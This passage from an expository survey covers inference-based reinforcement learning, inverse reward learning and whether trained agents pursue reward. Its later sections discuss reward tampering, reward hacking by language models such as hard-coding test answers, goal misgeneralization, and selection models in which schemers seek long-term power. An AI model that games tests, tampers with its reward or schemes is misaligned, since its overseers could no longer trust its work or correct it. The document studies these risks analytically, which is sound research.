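where $n(s,a)$ is how often the agent has taken action $a$ in state $s$, and $\sigma$ reflects how uncertain it was to begin with. The bonus follows from the formula for $K$ if beliefs about rewards are normally distributed with variance $\sigma^2/n$. O'Donoghue proved that regret, averaged over the agent's prior, grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps. An agent that runs 100 times as long therefore has about ten times the regret, or a tenth as much per step. In the DeepSea experiments, K-learning did about as well as Thompson sampling.

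### Keeping a plan consistent

Choosing each action according to the probability that it is best can still fail when a plan takes several steps. *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (Tarbouriech, Lattimore and O'Donoghue, 2023) illustrates this with a chain of states. The last state gives a reward of +1 or −1, with equal prior probability. In every earlier state, the agent can move right for a tiny negative reward or leave the chain for zero reward.

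The best plan is to go all the way if the last state gives a reward of +1, and to leave at once if it gives −1. In each state, "right" is therefore the best action with probability ½. An agent that goes right with probability ½ in every state will usually go part of the way and then leave, which cannot be best in either environment. In a chain of 20 states, this agent takes about 524,000 episodes to reach the end.

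Tarbouriech and colleagues fix this by asking how probable it is that an action is best *given* that the best policy would have led to the current state. An agent in the second state has moved right, which makes sense only if the last state gives a reward of +1, so it should continue to the end.

| Policy | Goes right from the first state | Goes right from later states | Expected episodes to reach the end |
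|---|---|---|---|
| soft Q-learning | ½ | ½ | about 524,000 |
| probability that the action is best | ½ | ½ | about 524,000 |
| the same, given that the best policy leads here | ½ | 1 | 2 |
| Thompson sampling | ½, decided once per episode | 1 | 2 |
| VAPOR | 1 | 1 | 1 |

This conditional probability is usually too hard to compute, so they approximate it with an optimisation problem called VAPOR. Let $\lambda(s,a)$ be the probability that a policy reaches state $s$ and takes action $a$ there, with each time step counted separately. If the agent knows the dynamics but not the rewards, VAPOR maximises

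$$\sum_{s,a}\lambda(s,a)\Big(\mathbb{E}[r(s,a)]+\sigma(s,a)\sqrt{-2\log\lambda(s,a)}\Big)$$

The second term is a bonus for choices whose rewards are uncertain and which the policy rarely makes. It disappears as the uncertainty $\sigma$ goes to zero, leaving ordinary reward maximisation. In Levine's objective, by contrast, the entropy bonus stays the same however much the agent learns.

Tarbouriech and colleagues proved that VAPOR's average regret is at most of order $L\sqrt{SAT}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, for $S$ states, $A$ actions, episodes of $L$ steps and $T$ steps in total. This matches the best known bounds for Thompson sampling and K-learning. They also showed that Thompson sampling, averaged over its random draws, visits states and actions with exactly the probabilities that VAPOR approximates, and that K-learning is nearly the same as VAPOR with one temperature shared by all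 states and actions.

VAPOR learned DeepSea faster than either. On 57 Atari games, a simplified version for neural networks reached a standard agent's best score with about half as much experience. It needed about two thirds as much experience as the same agent with a fixed entropy bonus.

Other researchers have changed what goes into the graph. *EUBRL* (2025) splits the optimality variable into two cases, so that the agent pursues information where it is uncertain and reward where it is confident. *Not all uncertainty is alike* (2026) studies slot machines whose hidden payoffs drift. Its model includes those payoffs, and the agent explores because it conditions on future success, without a separate bonus. An agent that assumes success can therefore still explore if the graph also represents what the agent doesn't know.

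### Uncertainty about learned values

Fellows, Mahajan and colleagues (2018), in *VIREL*, keep an optimality variable but tie it to the agent's current estimates. Let $\hat Q$ be the learned estimate of expected return, and $\varepsilon$ a measure of how badly it violates the Bellman equation. Then

$$p(O=1\mid s,a)=\exp\left(\frac{\hat Q(s,a)-\max_{b}\hat Q(s,b)}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

$O=1$ now means roughly "this action is best according to the current estimates", and $\varepsilon$ is the temperature. While the estimates are poor, the policy is random. As they improve, the temperature falls and the policy settles on the best action, which a maximum-entropy policy with a fixed temperature never quite does.

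They give an example of the harm a fixed temperature can do. An agent can either collect a reward of 1 or go to a state with 100 actions, none of which earns any reward. At a temperature of 1 and without discounting, the maximum-entropy policy goes to that state 97% of the time because it can act so randomly there.

In tests on simulated robots, VIREL's algorithms matched soft actor-critic on simple tasks and clearly beat it on hard ones, such as controlling a humanoid. These results provide little evidence about exploration driven by uncertainty, because VIREL beat soft actor-critic both when it adapted the entropy term to the estimated error and when it kept the term's weight constant. Fellows and colleagues suggest the advantage may come from using ordinary value functions instead of soft ones.

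VIREL also wouldn't solve the problem of the unknown action. It uses one temperature for all actions, so if there are 100 actions, the one with the lowest estimated value has at most a 1% chance of being chosen at any temperature.

### What the objection leaves standing

Levine's derivation takes the reward function and the dynamics as given. An agent that knows both has nothing to discover, so the derivation contains no mistake about exploration. But Levine also says that the dynamics are generally unknown, and lists "a natural exploration strategy based on entropy maximization" among the benefits of the approach. The objection applies to that claim because, although acting randomly produces some exploration, the entropy bonus spreads probability across actions instead of directing it towards what the agent is uncertain about, as Rawat notes.

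O'Donoghue and colleagues accept that algorithms based on Levine's model are easy to implement with neural networks and work extremely well when exploration isn't the bottleneck. For example, a robot that gets a little more reward for each improvement in its gait doesn't need to search for a distant reward. They also accept the probabilities as "dummy variables", useful for deriving algorithms as long as nobody reads them as beliefs about which action is best. The textbook-length survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) similarly presents the model as a way to compute policies and says in a footnote that exploration needs additional techniques, citing Tarbouriech and colleagues.

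### Reward as evidence about a hidden objective

So far, the agent has been uncertain about how to get reward, but not about whether reward is the right thing to pursue. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) repeats a textbook example of how this can go wrong, in which the best policy for a vacuum robot rewarded for cleaning up dirt is to dump the dirt out and clean it up again. The paper instead describes a game between a human, who knows the reward function, and a robot, which doesn't. The robot's payoff is the human's reward, so it has a reason to find out what the human wants.

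Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from someone's ordinary behaviour. In the cooperative version, a game between a human and a robot, the human can also choose actions that teach the robot the reward function. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) found a much faster way to solve such games in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In their solutions, the human teaches, and the robot does better by interpreting the human's actions as teaching.

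An engineer's written reward function can also be evidence of what the engineer wants. The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* credits Hadfield-Menell and colleagues with introducing *inverse reward design* in 2017. In this method, the agent infers the true reward function from the written one and the environment the engineer had in mind. For example, if an engineer wrote the reward function about warning lights with only the simulator in mind, it would leave the agent uncertain about what the engineer wants in the workshop with faulty wiring.

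In *Evidentialism about Reward*, the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx (2026) applies the idea to reward signals themselves, focusing mainly on human and animal minds. Reward is supposed to be both a simple signal that drives learning, such as the response to sugar, and what the agent is ultimately trying to get. He argues that these are different things in natural agents, and that the signal is evidence about a hidden quantity, "basic value", much as light on the retina is evidence we use to judge how far away an object is.

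A hidden parameter $\theta$ determines how valuable each outcome is. The agent updates its beliefs about $\theta$ by Bayes' rule as signals arrive, and it chooses actions with high expected value under those beliefs. Ordinary reinforcement learning is the special case where the signal and the value are the same.

### When the agent can tamper with the signal

The two readings of reward lead to opposite recommendations if the agent can alter the signal. Suppose a robot's owner wants either the kitchen or the garage tidied, with equal probability. A display shows 1 if the robot tidies the right room and 0 if it tidies the wrong one, but the robot can also rewire the display to show 10.

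| Action | Expected number on the display | Expected value to the owner |
|---|---|---|
| tidy the kitchen | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| tidy the garage | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| rewire the display | 10 | 0 |

The robot should rewire the display if the number is its objective, but doing so achieves nothing if the number is evidence about what the owner wants. The rewired display would show 10 whichever room the owner cares about, so by Bayes' rule the robot's beliefs would not change. The robot would also lose its source of information, when it could have learned what the owner wants by tidying either room once.

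Levine's model works with either column as the reward and gives no basis for choosing between them. With the number on the display as the reward and a temperature of 1, the policy rewires the display 99.99% of the time. With the value to the owner as the reward, it does so 23% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 0.3% of the time at 0.1.

De Font-Reaulx concludes that a rational agent of this kind wouldn't tamper with its reward, because it would be deliberately producing misleading evidence about its own objective. This depends on the agent knowing that tampering breaks the link between signal and value. Suppose the robot initially thinks there is a 1% chance that its owner values rewired displays at 10. If it knows that a rewired display shows 10 whatever the owner values, its estimate stays at 1%. If it thinks the display is always accurate, a single try raises its estimate to 100%, and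 it will go on rewiring.

Simpler learning rules lack this protection. De Font-Reaulx notes that standard value learning, which just moves its estimates towards the signals it receives, finds the true values if the signals are right on average. It fails if they are systematically misleading, for example if the true objective is healthy eating but the signal responds to sugar. A rewired display is misleading in the same way. This kind of learner has no model of where its signals come from, so it would learn to value the rewiring.

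*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) examines how to protect an agent from false reward signals without knowing which ones are false. In its example, one state has an observed reward just below 1 and is worth that much, while another has an observed reward of 1 and is worth nothing. An agent that maximises observed reward picks the worthless state. The paper suggests *quantilisation*, choosing at random among options that look good enough. If 100 states have observed rewards of at least 0.9 and only one of them is false, a random choice among them is worth at least 0.89 on average. With longer plans, the options must get their rewards from different places, because a hundred plans that look different might otherwise all pass through the same corrupt state.

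### Whether a policy is a belief

Levine's policy is inferred in the sense that Bayes' rule produces it. Rawat describes this as computation rather than statistical inference, which seems the right distinction. The unknown action's probability of 0.4% is the correct answer to a hypothetical question about which actions would survive a certain filter, but the agent's probability that this action is best is 50%.

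Multiplying every reward by ten gives the agent no new information and leaves each action's probability of being best unchanged, but it lowers the chance that Levine's policy chooses the unknown action from 0.4% to 0.0001%. *MDP Planning as Policy Inference* (2026) infers a distribution over whole policies instead of single actions, and describes acting on it as a form of Thompson sampling. Larger returns also make this distribution more concentrated, so its spread does not purely reflect what the agent has yet to learn.

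Thompson sampling comes closest to making a policy a belief, since it chooses each policy with the probability the agent assigns to that policy being best. This match is a design choice that rationality doesn't require. In the 100-action example, the ideal agent thinks the unknown action has a 50% chance of being best but always tries it first, where Thompson sampling would try it first only half the time.

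## Recovering an objective from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning reverses Levine's calculation, which derives a policy from a reward function. It starts with observed behaviour and infers a reward function that would explain it. The result is an as-if objective, meaning that the agent behaves as if it were optimising that reward. Many reward functions usually fit the same behaviour, so the result depends partly on the analyst's assumptions.

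Levine describes the task as learning $p(O=1\mid s,a)$ from demonstrations in which $O$ was true at every step. This is possible without examples of failure because the model predicts which actions go with success, so if demonstrators rarely take an action, the analyst infers that it rarely succeeds. The method gives only relative probabilities, because halving every action's probability of success would leave the mix of demonstrated actions unchanged.

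### Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning

Suppose an engine owner has a worn engine in the last period, and over 1,000 such occasions keeps it 668 times and replaces it 332 times. With a uniform action prior and a temperature of 1, the odds of keeping are the exponential of the difference in reward, so

$$r(\text{keep})-r(\text{replace})=\log\frac{668}{332}\approx 0.70$$

This is the difference between the rewards of −0.8 and −1.5 in the shifted engine example. An observer can infer the difference from the choices, but not the two rewards themselves.

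With more steps, an action also reflects what the owner expects to happen later. The analyst then looks for the reward parameters $\phi$ that make all the observed actions most probable:

$$\max_\phi\;\sum_i\sum_t\log p\big(a_{t,i}\mid s_{t,i},\,O_{1:T}=1,\,\phi\big)$$

Here $i$ numbers the demonstrations. Ziebart and colleagues assume that reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as miles of motorway or the number of left turns. Their method finds the weights as follows:

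1. Start with arbitrary weights.
2. Work backwards from the end to find the probability of each action under these weights.
3. Work forwards from the start to find how often this policy would visit each state, and so how much of each feature it would collect on average.
4. Raise the weights of features that the demonstrators collected more of than the policy does, lower the others, and go back to step 2.

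Step 4 follows the slope of the log-likelihood, which for each weight is the observed amount of the feature minus the expected amount. In the example with one choice, with a reward difference of zero, the expected number of engines kept is 500. The owner kept 668, so the procedure raises the estimated difference to 0.70, where the expected number is also 668. In a deterministic environment, the log-likelihood has no lower peaks where the procedure could get stuck.

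Once the averages match, the policy earns as much reward as the demonstrators under any weighting of the features, including their true one. The method can therefore imitate people without identifying what they want.

Ziebart and colleagues applied maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning to over 100,000 miles of driving, recorded from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers over 12 weeks. They used 22 features to describe the more than 300,000 segments of the road network. Given the start and destination of a new trip, the model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's route, compared with 72.4% for a model that always picks the fastest route. This is good evidence that the learned feature weights help to predict routes, but it doesn't show whether the weights describe what the drivers cared about.

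### Habit or preference

The estimate of 0.70 assumed that the owner had no habits. In general, the probability of an action is proportional to its prior probability times $\exp(Q)$, and the prior can move into the reward:

$$p_0(a\mid s)\exp\big(r(s,a)\big)=\exp\big(r(s,a)+\log p_0(a\mid s)\big)$$

The same step works for whole trajectories, because both the priors and the exponentials multiply. Every row of this table therefore describes an owner who keeps the worn engine 66.8% of the time:

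| Prior probability of keeping | Reward for keeping minus reward for replacing |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.70 |
| 0.668 | 0 |
| 0.9 | −1.50 |

Someone who wanted to help the owner should keep the engine in the first case and replace it in the last, and in the middle case the choice makes no difference. Paying the owner to replace engines wouldn't show which case is true, because a payment worth one unit of reward would multiply the odds of replacing by 2.72 in all three.

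Temperature causes a similar problem. A reward difference of 0.70 at a temperature of 1 produces the same choices as a difference of 7 at a temperature of 10. An owner who chooses erratically may care little about engines, or may care a lot and make many mistakes.

### Reward shaping

*Reward shaping* adds a term that depends on how the state changes. Let $\Phi(s)$ be any number assigned to each state, and $\gamma$ the discount factor. The shaped reward is

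$$r'(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\Phi(s')\big]-\Phi(s)$$

Whatever the shaping adds on entering a state, it takes away on leaving, so over a long run only the value for the starting state remains. All policies gain or lose the same amount. For example, with Rawat's engine and a discount of 0.9, setting $\Phi$ to 0 for a good engine and −2 for a worn one gives

| State | Action | Reward | Shaped reward |
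|---|---|---|---|
| good | keep | 1 | 0.1 |
| good | replace | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| worn | keep | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| worn | replace | −0.5 | 1.5 |

Both columns lead to exactly the same behaviour, for a reward maximiser and for a maximum-entropy agent, even though the shaped rewards seem to describe someone who loves replacing worn engines and hardly cares about running good ones.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved that this is the only ambiguity for a maximum-entropy agent if the analyst knows the policy, the dynamics, the discount and the temperature $\alpha$, and the action prior is uniform. Every reward function that fits has the form

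$$r(s,a)=\alpha\log\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[v(s')\big]$$

where $v$ can be any function of the state. It turns out to be the soft value function for that reward. Counting unknowns gives the same answer. The engine has four rewards, one for each state and action, but the policy supplies only one independent number per state, which leaves two undetermined.

Perfectly optimal behaviour reveals even less. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell characterised all the reward functions for which an observed policy is optimal. These always include a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal. As a heuristic for choosing among the rest, they suggested picking a reward function that makes the observed policy better than the alternatives by as wide a margin as possible. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) still calls the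 problem "inherently ill-posed".

### When the ambiguity matters

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) compares the ambiguity in a data source with the ambiguity an application can tolerate. An engineer who only wants to imitate the engine owner can use either column of rewards.

Skalse and Abate (2024) proved in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that all the reward functions that fit a maximum-entropy agent's behaviour rank every possible policy in the same order, as long as the dynamics and the discount stay the same. If the agent is optimal instead, we can infer the best policies from the data but usually not how the others compare.

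The original and shaped rewards can favour different actions once the environment changes. Suppose good engines stop wearing out. Under the original rewards, replacing a worn engine gives a discounted return of 8.5 and keeping it forever gives 2, so the owner should replace it. Under the shaped rewards, replacing it gives 2.4 and keeping it forever gives 4. An engineer who had recovered the shaped rewards would therefore build a program that never replaces the worn engine, although the program would have acted just like the owner in the old workshop.

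Skalse and Abate measure how differently two reward functions rank policies on a scale from 0 to 1. They show that after any change to the dynamics, however small, the reward functions that fitted the old behaviour can differ by 1, the maximum. A change in the discount has the same effect, except in environments where actions don't affect the next state. This is possible because $\Phi$ can be arbitrarily large, so even a tiny change in the dynamics can outweigh the true reward. This is a worst-case result. An algorithm that prefers small or simple rewards may do much better, but the observed behaviour doesn't guarantee that it will.

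### Wrong assumptions about rationality

An analyst also needs a *behavioural model*, which describes how a reward function leads to behaviour. The maximum-entropy agent is one such model. Another is Boltzmann exploration, which calculates $Q$ as if the agent would act optimally afterwards.

Ziebart and colleagues show how these two models differ when three equally good routes lead from A to B. One route branches off at the start, while the other two share a road and split later. Maximum-entropy drivers take each route a third of the time. Drivers who follow the other model take the separate route half the time, because they see two equally good options at the first junction. If an analyst assumes the second model but the drivers follow the first, the analyst will expect half the drivers to take the separate route, find that only a third do, and wrongly infer that the route is worse.

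The mistake can reverse the ranking of two actions. With two periods to go, the maximum-entropy engine owner keeps a worn engine 52.5% of the time. Fitting the second model to this behaviour would put the best return from keeping the engine 0.10 above the best return from replacing it, when it is actually 0.10 below.

Skalse and Abate worked out which errors each model tolerates. For both of these models, the inferred reward function is guaranteed to rank policies correctly if the analyst's only error is in the temperature, but not if there is any other error. If the analyst only needs the best policy, the second model tolerates any demonstrator who takes every action sometimes and the best action most often. The model that assumes perfect optimality tolerates no errors. People are likely to violate all three models, since they often discount the future inconsistently and respond to risk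 in ways that expected reward doesn't capture.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an analyst can infer without assuming any behavioural model. They divide a person into a reward function and a *planner*, which turns the reward function into a policy. If the planner can be anything, every reward function fits every policy. Three simple explanations fit any engine owner:

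| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| ignores the reward function and does what the owner does | zero everywhere |
| takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the owner does, 0 for anything else |
| takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the owner does, 0 for anything else |

Preferring simple explanations doesn't rule these out, because they are about as short as an explanation can be. Reversing the signs in a sensible explanation also gives another explanation of nearly the same length. For example, a chess player who always loses could be a weak player who wants to win or a strong one who wants to lose.

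The impossibility result is nearly trivial to prove, but Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that sensible explanations are more complicated than silly ones. Their main evidence is that people's judgements of rationality vary and depend on many details. Still, people often agree about what others want. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what counts as rational, and that a program would need some of these assumptions too.

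### Ways to narrow the set

Watching the same agent in several environments helps identify its reward function if the behavioural model is right. Cao and colleagues proved that two environments are enough to determine a maximum-entropy agent's reward function up to a constant, if their dynamics or discounts differ suitably. The two engine workshops meet this condition. Both columns of rewards fit the owner's behaviour in the workshop where good engines wear out, but they predict different behaviour in the one where good engines last, so watching the owner there would show which column is right.

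With a known end date, the analyst can recover the rewards without a second environment. In the deterministic version of the engine example, the log odds of keeping a worn engine are 0.70 in the last period and 0.10 in the period before. The gap of 0.60 is how much more a good engine is worth than a worn one in the last period. If the rewards don't change over time and the analyst knows what the owner gets at the end, this gap and the owner's choices in the last period determine all the rewards up to a constant.

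An experimenter could separate habit from preference by making one decision cover ten identical engines, which multiplies the rewards by ten but leaves the owner's habit and temperature unchanged. An owner with no habit who prefers keeping worn engines would then keep them 99.9% of the time. An owner who acts purely from habit would still keep them 66.8% of the time, and one whose habit had outweighed a preference for replacing them would almost always replace them.

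Assumptions about the reward function itself can also help recover it. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) assumes that the function has a simple structure, such as being zero almost everywhere.

None of this answers Armstrong and Mindermann, since a planner that ignores rewards can do so in every environment and at any stakes. Researchers could instead try to learn the behavioural model from data. Skalse and Abate cite a 2019 experiment in which Shah and colleagues learned the behavioural model and the reward function in separate steps and ran into significant practical difficulties. They also cite Chan and colleagues, who found in 2021 that a wrong model can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but that a more accurate model reduces them. An imperfect model may therefore be useful in practice even when no theorem guarantees it.

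### Demonstrations that somebody else filtered

A recovered reward function can also describe the preferences of the person who selected the records instead of the person whose behaviour was recorded. For example, engine owners might replace worn engines 75% of the time in the last period, while a filing clerk who prefers cautious spending saves 90% of the records in which the owner kept the engine but only 10% of those in which the owner replaced it.

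| | Keep | Replace | Inferred reward for keeping minus replacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| all decisions | 250 | 750 | −1.10 |
| saved records | 225 | 75 | +1.10 |

The saved records suggest that owners like keeping worn engines, when they actually prefer to replace them. For a single choice, filtering adds the logarithm of the choice's probability of passing the filter to the recovered reward. If owners choose by tossing a coin, all of the recovered reward comes from the clerk's filtering. The mathematics is the same for a habit, so nobody can tell from the saved choices alone that they were filtered.

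An analyst who knows the clerk's rates can correct for the filter with inverse probability weighting. But many datasets contain only demonstrations that somebody judged to be good, with no record of what they rejected or why. Ziebart and colleagues discarded about 30% of the taxi trips for being too short, too noisy or too roundabout. That was sensible for a study of how drivers reach a destination, but it means we can't infer from the learned costs how willing the drivers were to go round in circles, perhaps while looking for passengers.

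If a program learns to imitate the saved records, the clerk's preferences affect how it behaves. The same recovered reward function then describes the program reasonably well, though it still describes the owners badly.

### Language models

Language models after fine-tuning are a favourable case for inverse reinforcement learning, because researchers often have the starting model as well. It serves as a known action prior. If training with a KL penalty reaches its target distribution, then for answers to the same prompt

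$$r(x)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)}+\text{constant}$$

Suppose training raises the share of polite answers from 50% to 90%. The ratio of new to old share is 1.8 for polite answers and 0.2 for impolite ones, so the reward for politeness was $\beta\log 9$, or about $2.20\beta$. Without knowing $\beta$, researchers can't tell whether the reward was large or the penalty was weak.

*IR$^3$* (2026) uses this formula to look for *reward hacking*, in which a model earns high reward in ways that its designers didn't intend. The formula is hard to calculate directly, so the method trains a separate network to pick out one answer from the fine-tuned model among several from the starting model. The network scores each answer, and the exponentials of the scores, rescaled to sum to one, are its estimated probabilities that each answer is the fine-tuned one. In the politeness example, if one answer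 is polite and the other isn't, the polite one came from the fine-tuned model with probability 0.9. To match this probability, the network must score polite answers 2.20 higher, which is the reward divided by $\beta$.

The paper acknowledges that several reward functions can produce the same policy. For example, adding a constant to the scores of all answers to one prompt doesn't change the guesses, so you can't tell from the scores whether a good medical answer earned more reward than a good joke.

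*Beyond Imitation* (2025) applies inverse reinforcement learning to ordinary fine-tuning on demonstrations. It shows that the log-probability of each *token* (a word or word fragment) equals a reward for that token plus a shaping term. The shaping terms largely cancel over a whole answer. If a model gives two answers to the same prompt with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1, their total rewards differ by log 4, or 1.39, however the credit is divided among the tokens. The paper compares the log-probabilities with a baseline to get a reward for every token, then trains the model further on these rewards. This training doesn't require the token rewards to be the ones the demonstrators had in mind.

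Accuracy is hard to interpret in this work. In the politeness example with one answer from each model, even a perfect network would pick the fine-tuned model's answer only 70% of the time, because the two answers are often equally polite. A perfect score function can also misrepresent the training reward if training didn't reach its target. In the earlier example of two right answers, policy-gradient training raised the common one's probability from 9% to 98.6% and lowered the rare one's from 1% to 0.4%. The formula would score the rare answer 3.3 lower than the common one, although both earned full reward.

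A good test would therefore use models whose training reward is known, and compare that reward with the reconstructed one on answers that neither model often gives. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) proposes another benchmark, based on psychologists' models of how people infer one another's goals. These psychological models include the kind of shared assumptions about rationality that Armstrong and Mindermann call for, but they were developed for people, and a language model might need different ones.

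## What a trained agent is optimising

The parallel between reward and selection invites a short argument about what a trained agent wants:

1. Training moves the policy towards the behaviour that results from conditioning on high reward.
2. Therefore the agent's behaviour maximises reward.
3. Therefore reward is what the agent aims at.

Training often leaves the policy far from the conditioned distribution, because it can reinforce only actions the policy samples and it raises the probability of rare actions slowly. Even a policy that reached that distribution would generally maximise reward plus entropy (or, in fine-tuning, reward minus a KL penalty) rather than reward alone.

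Reward shapes behaviour only through the situations that come up in training. A maintenance program that replaces engines when a warning light is on earns full reward in the simulator, then throws out good engines in a workshop where faulty wiring turns on the light.

Finally, an agent that earned as much reward as possible in every situation might still have a different goal. Of three salespeople who always meet their targets, one might want the bonus, another a promotion that will one day let them run the company, and the third satisfied customers. Their sales figures would look the same, but their behaviour would differ if the firm stopped paying bonuses.

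These objections don't settle whether trained agents aim at reward. Researchers disagree, and recent experiments on large models have begun to provide some evidence.

### Reward as a cause of habits

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that reinforcement learning doesn't generally produce reward optimisers, meaning agents that reliably prefer getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. A reward optimiser would press the button itself if it could.

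The argument is that each press of the button strengthens the computations that led to the robot's action, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. If the robot wasn't thinking about the button, the press doesn't strengthen thoughts about it. By the time the robot understands what the button does, it may already care about tidy rooms. It can then foresee that pressing the button would train it to press more and tidy less, which gives it a reason not to press it.

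Turner argues that selecting agents for high reward doesn't necessarily make them seek it, just as evolution selected people for genetic fitness but people don't generally try to maximise it. Selection for reward also selects equally strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the robot gets reward only at the bin, and the bin is the only red object in the room, training favours going to the bin and going to red objects as much as seeking reward.

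Some algorithms provably converge on the policy with the highest expected return, but Turner doubts that those proofs apply to real-world agents, because they can't try everything. For example, a drug on the other side of the world might be extremely rewarding, but nothing in a person's learning forces them to seek it out.

Ringer's *Models Don't "Get Reward"* (2022) makes a similar case in terms of selection. It compares reinforcement learning to asking 100 dogs to sit, breeding from those that do and killing the others, rather than to the usual example of giving a dog a biscuit when it sits. Such breeding eventually produces a dog that sits on command, although no dog ever got a biscuit. Similarly, a typical training program collects a model's runs, scores them afterwards and changes the model's parameters, without giving the model anything.

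Ringer goes too far in concluding that a learned goal obviously won't be to get more reward, because the model never sees any. A language model is trained on text about reinforcement learning before its own reinforcement learning begins, and it can often work out how a program will score its answer, for instance by finding the test files. The breeding comparison also leaves out how training gets from one model to the next. A commenter on Ringer's post warned against thinking of training as just picking some model with a good score.

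### Agents that predict reward

In 2023, Turner added a note limiting the essay to *model-free* policy gradients, which adjust a policy directly without learning a model of the environment. Other agents do calculate expected reward before they act. Go programs such as AlphaZero search possible continuations and choose moves they predict will lead to a win, which is also what their training rewarded.

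Model-free training can also produce an agent that tracks reward. Suppose one of two levers gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0, and they swap every 20 pulls. A network without memory can only learn a fixed preference, so it picks the rewarded lever half the time. A network that remembers its last pull and reward can learn to switch levers whenever it gets no reward. It then picks correctly 95% of the time, without further changes to its parameters. Critics of Turner's essay have used examples like this to show that the training method doesn't determine whether the trained agent pursues reward.

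Even so, an agent that plans with a learned value estimate maximises the estimate, which can be wrong outside training. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on a game where a coin always lay at the end of the level. The part of the agent that estimated value learned to use location as a stand-in for the coin. Planning with those estimates would take an agent to the end of the level even when the coin was somewhere else.

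The strongest reply to Turner concerns agents that understand their own training. Paul Christiano argued in the comments on Turner's essay that a system with a sophisticated understanding of the world will tend to get more reward by choosing the actions it expects to lead to reward than by trying to complete the task. Training should therefore favour the reward-seeking policy over time. The two policies get the same reward only if reward agrees perfectly with task completion, which Christiano considers an extremely strong condition.

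Even a small disagreement between the reward and the intended task could matter. Suppose that 1% of coding tasks come with a faulty test, which only a wrong program passes. A policy that does every task properly earns an average reward of 0.99, while one that does whatever passes the test earns 1. If training followed the replicator equation, the odds of the second policy would grow by about 1% per round, or about 150-fold in 500 rounds, which would raise its share from 1% to 61%.

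Steven Byrnes replied to Christiano that the order of events matters. If reward and task completion agree in the early examples, an agent may come to want the task completed, and a capable agent could then avoid exploring the situations that would change what it wants. A policy also doesn't have to aim at reward to earn the full 1. One that does the task properly but habitually cheats on faulty tests would earn it too.

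### Hacking a test and wanting reward

Since 2022, language models have often hacked their rewards, for example by writing programs that contain the expected test answers instead of solving the problem. Some people see this as a refutation of Turner's essay. Turner replies that the essay was about *reward optimisation*, which means trying to increase the reward signal for its own sake, and that nearly all the observed cases are *specification gaming*, which means finding unintended outputs that score well. In an Anthropic experiment that gradually nudged a model towards changing its own reward function, the model did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

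Turner also withdrew one of his original arguments, that an agent can't learn to seek reward early in training because it doesn't yet know what reward is. Language models do know what reward is, so he considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that ordinary training won't produce it spontaneously. A result would prove him wrong only if a model chose reward over task completion more than 70% of the time in a variety of tasks and also tried to influence the reward signal itself, for instance by deceiving whatever assigns the reward.

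The distinction is sound, but the test is demanding. A model could optimise only for its score and still never interfere with the reward signal, because in most training tasks the easiest way to score well is to produce output that the grader rates highly. Conversely, as Turner points out, a model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do this" might only be using a common phrase for doing well.

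### Which motivations survive selection

The *behavioural selection model*, which Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed in December 2025, compares possible motivations by how well they would do in training. It describes an AI model as a collection of *cognitive patterns*, computations that influence its actions in some contexts. Training selects a pattern if it increases the pattern's influence.

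One way to predict which patterns gain influence is to draw a causal graph of what a pattern's actions lead to. A coding agent's actions affect how many tests its program passes and what score a reward model gives it. These determine the reward, which determines whether the pattern has influence through deployment. That influence has further consequences, such as long-term power.

Three kinds of motivation fit this graph equally well. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* develops the first row of the table further.

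| Kind | What it pursues | Why training favours it |
|---|---|---|
| fitness-seeker | influence in deployment, or a close cause of it such as reward | it pursues what selection depends on |
| schemer | something that influence in deployment would help it get, such as long-term power | it needs to be selected first |
| kludge | a mixture of narrower things, such as passing tests and pleasing the reward model | together they produce the rewarded behaviour on the training tasks |

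The motivations that developers intend usually fit less well, because a model that follows instructions loses reward wherever the reward function is wrong.

Mallen and Shlegeris use "motivation" broadly enough to include a tendency to close every bracket the model has opened. A kludge of motivations might therefore consist entirely of habits, with no outcome that the agent chooses its actions to bring about.

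If two motivations produce the same behaviour in training, reward can't favour one over the other. Let $P(m)$ be the probability of motivation $m$ before selection and $w(m)$ how strongly training selects it. Then

$$P(m\mid \text{selected})\;\propto\;P(m)\,w(m)$$

When $w$ is equal, the relative probabilities stay as they were, so everything depends on the prior. Several considerations affect it:

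- Earlier training on human text may make the intended motivation familiar and easy to learn.
- A single goal that works everywhere may be simpler than many habits, and training can reinforce it in every environment. If a round of training in one environment raised a pattern's odds by 2%, and the change carried over fully, a pattern that worked in 300 environments would gain a factor of 380.
- Many different long-term goals lead to scheming, which raises its combined probability if each goal has a similar chance of arising.
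- A schemer has to keep reasoning about why it wants to be selected. If this reasoning never changes what it does in training, it may fade and leave a fitness-seeker.

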